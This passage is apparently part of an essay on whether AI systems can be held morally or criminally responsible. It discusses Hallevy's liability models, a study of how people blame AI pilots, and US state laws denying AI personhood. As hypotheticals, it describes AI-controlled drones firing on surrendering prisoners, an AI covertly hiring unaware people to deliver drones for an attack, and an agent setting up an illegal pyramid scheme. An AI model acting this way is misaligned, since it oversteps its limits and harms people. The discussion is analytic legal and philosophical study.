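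Free choice and control may be easier conditions for an AI to meet. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) suggests asking whether we have good reasons to explain a system's behaviour by treating it as an agent that has intentions, chooses between alternatives and controls what it does. The system's algorithm doesn't have to be random or unpredictable to pass this test. The philosopher Frank Martela applied a similar test to Voyager, an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and to an imaginary killer drone with the abilities of today's drones. He concluded that both have goals, make genuine choices and control their actions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*.

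Keshet (2026) disagrees in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, arguing that responsibility requires an agent that makes commitments, acts for reasons and regards its actions as its own. Keshet also argues that a language model's apparent intentions come from the people who made and use it, and that picking words partly at random is not choosing. The point about randomness does little to weaken List's argument, because List's test doesn't depend on whether words are picked at random. The point about commitments is harder to answer. The AI may have promised during testing to spare prisoners, but the copy flying the drones may have no record of the promise and no sense of being bound by it.

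The disagreement over whether an AI system can be held responsible reflects a disagreement about consciousness. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes one camp that thinks a sufficiently complex system could be a moral agent. Another camp holds that current systems are not moral agents because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons. Better performance alone would not persuade the second camp.

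The last possible condition is the capacity to suffer, which Robert Sparrow thinks punishment requires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that some existing systems already have wellbeing. It focuses on language agents, which combine a language model with software that stores observations, beliefs, desires and plans. If having a desire only requires a state that plays the right part in guiding behaviour, these agents have desires, and somebody could harm them by frustrating those desires. Many people would say that this isn't suffering unless the agent feels something. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30 per cent chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade.

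Blame also may not require suffering, since we can blame the dead, whom nobody can punish. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older debate about "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. If being responsible means being a fitting target for resentment, an AI that can't understand resentment is a poor candidate. If it only means having knowingly chosen the act, the AI at the river is a much better candidate.

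### Hallevy's three models

Criminal courts ask whether the accused did a forbidden act with the state of mind that the offence requires, so they don't have to settle what blame ultimately is. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three ways for the law to deal with crimes that involve AI.

In the first model, "perpetration via another", the AI is an instrument and the person who uses it is guilty. The law already treats innocent agents this way, such as the wife who gave her child an apple without knowing that Saunders had poisoned it. Under this model, a general who ordered an AI to kill prisoners would be guilty, as Saunders was.

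The second model covers crimes that nobody ordered but that somebody should have foreseen as a natural and probable consequence of their own actions. Hallevy imagines an autopilot instructed to protect its mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the autopilot kills him as a threat to the mission. The programmer didn't want anyone to die, but may be guilty of an offence of negligence. If the programmer had been planning some other crime, Hallevy would hold them liable for the killing as if they had intended it. This model fits a developer whose own tests showed that the AI ignored surrenders, but it doesn't cover harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

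Under the third model, the AI itself can be guilty. Hallevy argues that the law defines knowledge and intent quite narrowly. If knowing a fact means taking in information and processing it, a drone with a camera can know that a man has raised his hands. If intending a result means acting in order to bring it about, an AI with goals can intend one. A murder conviction doesn't require that the killer felt guilty. A court could order a convicted AI to be deleted, switched off for a period or made to work for the community.

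Other lawyers think this argument is too hasty. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Giannini classes Hallevy among the "expansionists" and calls him a "believer". But in the preface to a later book, Hallevy writes that perhaps the law should not impose criminal liability on machines yet, though such liability is an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the law's basic definitions change. A legislature could accept that reasoning and change the definitions, for instance by stating that only a human being or a company can have a guilty mind.

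A court would also have to decide which AI to punish. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that if a court shuts down one running copy of a model, the user can start another. If the court shuts down the whole model, it also punishes copies that did nothing. At the river, a thousand drones might be running the same model, though only 30 fired at the prisoners. The other copies may be innocent in some sense, but they would probably have done the same thing in the same situation, so a sensible army would ground them all. Grounding them would be a safety measure, like recalling cars with bad brakes, and wouldn't require finding any of them guilty.

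The paper also compares AI systems to psychopaths, who it says cannot be punished because they feel no remorse. But courts do punish psychopaths by sending them to prison, which they generally dislike. A more serious difficulty with punishing an AI is that it may have nothing it would mind losing.

### When people are the instruments

An AI that hires unaware people to assemble and deliver its drones reverses the roles in Hallevy's first model, which assumes that a person is using a machine. The AI is in the position of Saunders, and the driver with the sealed crates is in the position of Saunders's wife.

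When someone unknowingly helps commit a crime, a court normally holds whoever used them responsible. If an AI system used them, the law doesn't recognise it as a perpetrator, so there may be no guilty human when every helper is unaware. A helper who knew the plan would at least be morally guilty, though it is awkward to charge an accomplice without a principal offender.

The court could next consider the person who instructed the AI. But *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and returns to find that it has hired people and set up an illegal pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime.

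*Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes* lists perpetration through another person among the ways to take part in an international crime. Under the Rome Statute, this form of liability applies whether or not the other person is guilty. An AI that used innocent drivers to attack a crowd would match the description, but the International Criminal Court could not try it because the court can try only human beings.

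The law also treats the same words differently depending on whether they come from a person or a machine. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail climbed into the grounds of one of the Queen's residences with a crossbow, intending to kill her. When he had told an AI companion on the Replika app about his plan, it had replied, "That's very wise." The judge accepted that this encouragement was partly why Chail acted, but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. An English court held in 1997 that a man who hears of a planned murder and answers "oh goody" has given enough encouragement to be guilty of it, so a human friend who encouraged Chail might well have faced charges.

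Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving AI agents legal duties without making them full legal persons. Developers would have to build agents that follow the law, and users would have to avoid agents that don't. In practice, the penalties would fall on developers and users. The proposal could still help when none of the helpers knew what they were contributing to, because a prosecutor would only have to show that someone had released or used an agent that didn't meet the standard.

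### The comparison with corporations

Courts already hold something non-human responsible when they convict a company. A company has no body or feelings, but it can sign contracts, own property and commit crimes. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an Australian article on Hallevy's models, says the parallel with AI is immediately apparent.

Christian List developed the comparison between companies and AI systems in 2021. In List's account, a company can be an agent in its own right, because its decision-making procedures give it goals and beliefs that may differ from those of any one employee. It can be responsible for a choice if the choice matters morally and the company can judge the options and control which one it takes. List argues that an AI could in principle meet the same conditions. List would therefore let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have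 built them to act as moral agents, or if somebody else has accepted liability.

The usual objection to treating an AI like a company is that a company has assets and members. A fine takes money from its shareholders, who can replace the managers. The managers may also go to prison, so they have reasons to keep the company within the law. An AI has no shareholders, and its owner would pay any fine.

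A law could require each AI system to have a fund or insurance policy to compensate victims, and some AI agents already control cryptocurrency wallets. A court could keep an AI from paying for drones by emptying its wallet. But the fund would compensate victims just as well if the law called it the owner's insurance. If the fund were small, holding the AI responsible could protect the owner, as a company with almost no assets can protect its owners.

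An AI system also differs from a company in a way that concerns guilt more than money. A company's guilt generally derives from the guilt of a human being, which can't work for the AI because the difficulty there is that no human being is guilty.

### Whom people blame

Sparrow wrote that people typically "baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested this with a story based on Sparrow's example. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. Some participants read that the pilot was Woods, an experienced human, and the others that it was EMEX2, an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants then rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

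The researchers recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after removing those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, and the general more responsible when he had sent the AI.

| Country | Participants | AI pilot rated less responsible than human pilot | General rated more responsible with AI pilot |
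|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 103 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 87 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 117 | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The effect sizes in the last two columns are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a German who read about Woods would give the pilot a higher rating than a German who read about EMEX2 would in about 81 per cent of such pairs. For pairs of Americans, the figure would be about 67 per cent.

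People were nevertheless willing to blame the AI. Its average rating was significantly above the midpoint in the United States and Germany, and not significantly different from it in Japan. The researchers suggest that people may imagine malice or recklessness in the system, or may simply find it easiest to think of the AI as a person. The statement in the story that the AI could make its own decisions may also have encouraged them.

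The participants could not blame the manufacturer because they were not asked about it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) describes another experiment, which included a wider set of people and organisations connected with an AI or robot. Its participants judged all of them similarly responsible and similarly deserving of punishment. They blamed a supervisor more when the system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous, which fits the idea that people assign more blame to those with more control.

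### The wish to punish

John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots would create a "retribution gap". When something causes harm, people want to punish somebody. If the machine can't deserve punishment and no human does either, there is no one they can justly punish. Danaher feared that people would then punish someone who had done nothing wrong, that companies would shift blame to their machines, and that the public would lose trust in the law if courts kept refusing to punish anyone.

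Kneer and Christen treat their results as support for Danaher, because participants assigned the pilot and general together about the same average responsibility whether the pilot was an AI or a human. But they asked about responsibility, not punishment. In a 2023 draft of the paper, they noted that ideas about retribution don't necessarily carry over to blame, and that the evidence for an innate desire for retribution is mixed. The 2020 experiment provides more direct evidence, since its participants wanted to punish AI systems but did not believe this would satisfy the desire for retribution or deter anyone. They did think the systems could learn from their mistakes.

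*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) argues that the wish to punish doesn't justify punishing anyone when nobody is to blame. Kraaijeveld compares that wish to an unconscious prejudice, which people should take responsibility for and try to correct. The argument is right about what courts should do, but it offers little to the families of the soldiers at the river, who may reasonably want an investigation and an apology even if they accept that nobody should go to prison.

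Blaming the machine might also let people off. Kneer and Christen cite research by Feier and colleagues finding that people in charge can escape more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to another person. They also say their own participants partly excused the humans who work with an AI, but their figures for the general show the opposite. Participants blamed him more when he sent the AI than when he sent a human pilot. They still held him less responsible for what the AI did than they held a human pilot who dropped the bomb himself.

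One reply is that people can share responsibility without dividing it, as Glover's hundred bandits do. Civil courts often apply a similar principle when several people cause the same injury, letting the victim claim full damages from any one of them. On this view, blaming the AI at the river need not reduce the commander's blame for sending it out untested.

The reply is correct about what people deserve, but people may not assign blame this way. In Kneer and Christen's study, the general's share of the blame rose as the pilot's fell, as though participants had a fixed amount to distribute. One experiment can't establish that people think this way, especially as there are other good reasons to blame a general more for trusting a machine. But if they do, a company that persuades the public to see its AI as wicked will probably receive less blame itself.

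### Laws against AI personhood

Legislators in several US states have ruled out legal personhood for AI to try to stop companies from blaming their machines. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review. Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person", according to a summary on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), from Tennessee House Republicans, lists AI chief executives and chatbots that have run for office among the reasons for the law.

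Other attempts are unfinished. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill 94 to 2, but it stalled in the Senate, according to HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. In September, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would bar anyone from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

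Ohio's bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law (Meeker, 2025, *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*). Critics writing for News From The States object that the bill would settle by statute whether a machine can have feelings. The bill would also prevent an AI from owning property, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. This would rule out a version of List's proposal in which an AI held assets to pay for the harm it caused.

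A legislature can repeal such laws, so The Regulatory Review's article exaggerates when it says they close the question permanently because they have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. Its warning that officials and researchers may treat the matter as settled is more persuasive. In 1996 the US Congress barred a federal health agency from using funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, but funding for that research fell by 96 per cent.

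In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused. By 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI didn't need legal personality.

Denying AI personhood stops a company from naming its AI as the guilty party, which courts weren't going to accept anyway, but it doesn't make any person liable instead. Even under Kentucky's bill, the commander at the river could avoid conviction without blaming the AI, because prosecutors would still have to prove her own knowledge or carelessness. To hold people responsible in such cases, a legislature would also have to create duties for them, such as a duty not to release an agent that breaks the law.

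In *Responsibility Before Freedom*, Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023) argue that nothing should be given freedom of action unless it can respect the same freedom in others and face blame or punishment when it doesn't. Autonomous machines fail this test, so an army that accepted the argument would not let an AI decide whom to kill. Armies could use the principle to decide what not to hand over to machines, but it would not restrain an AI that got its drones by hiring people who never asked what they were handling.
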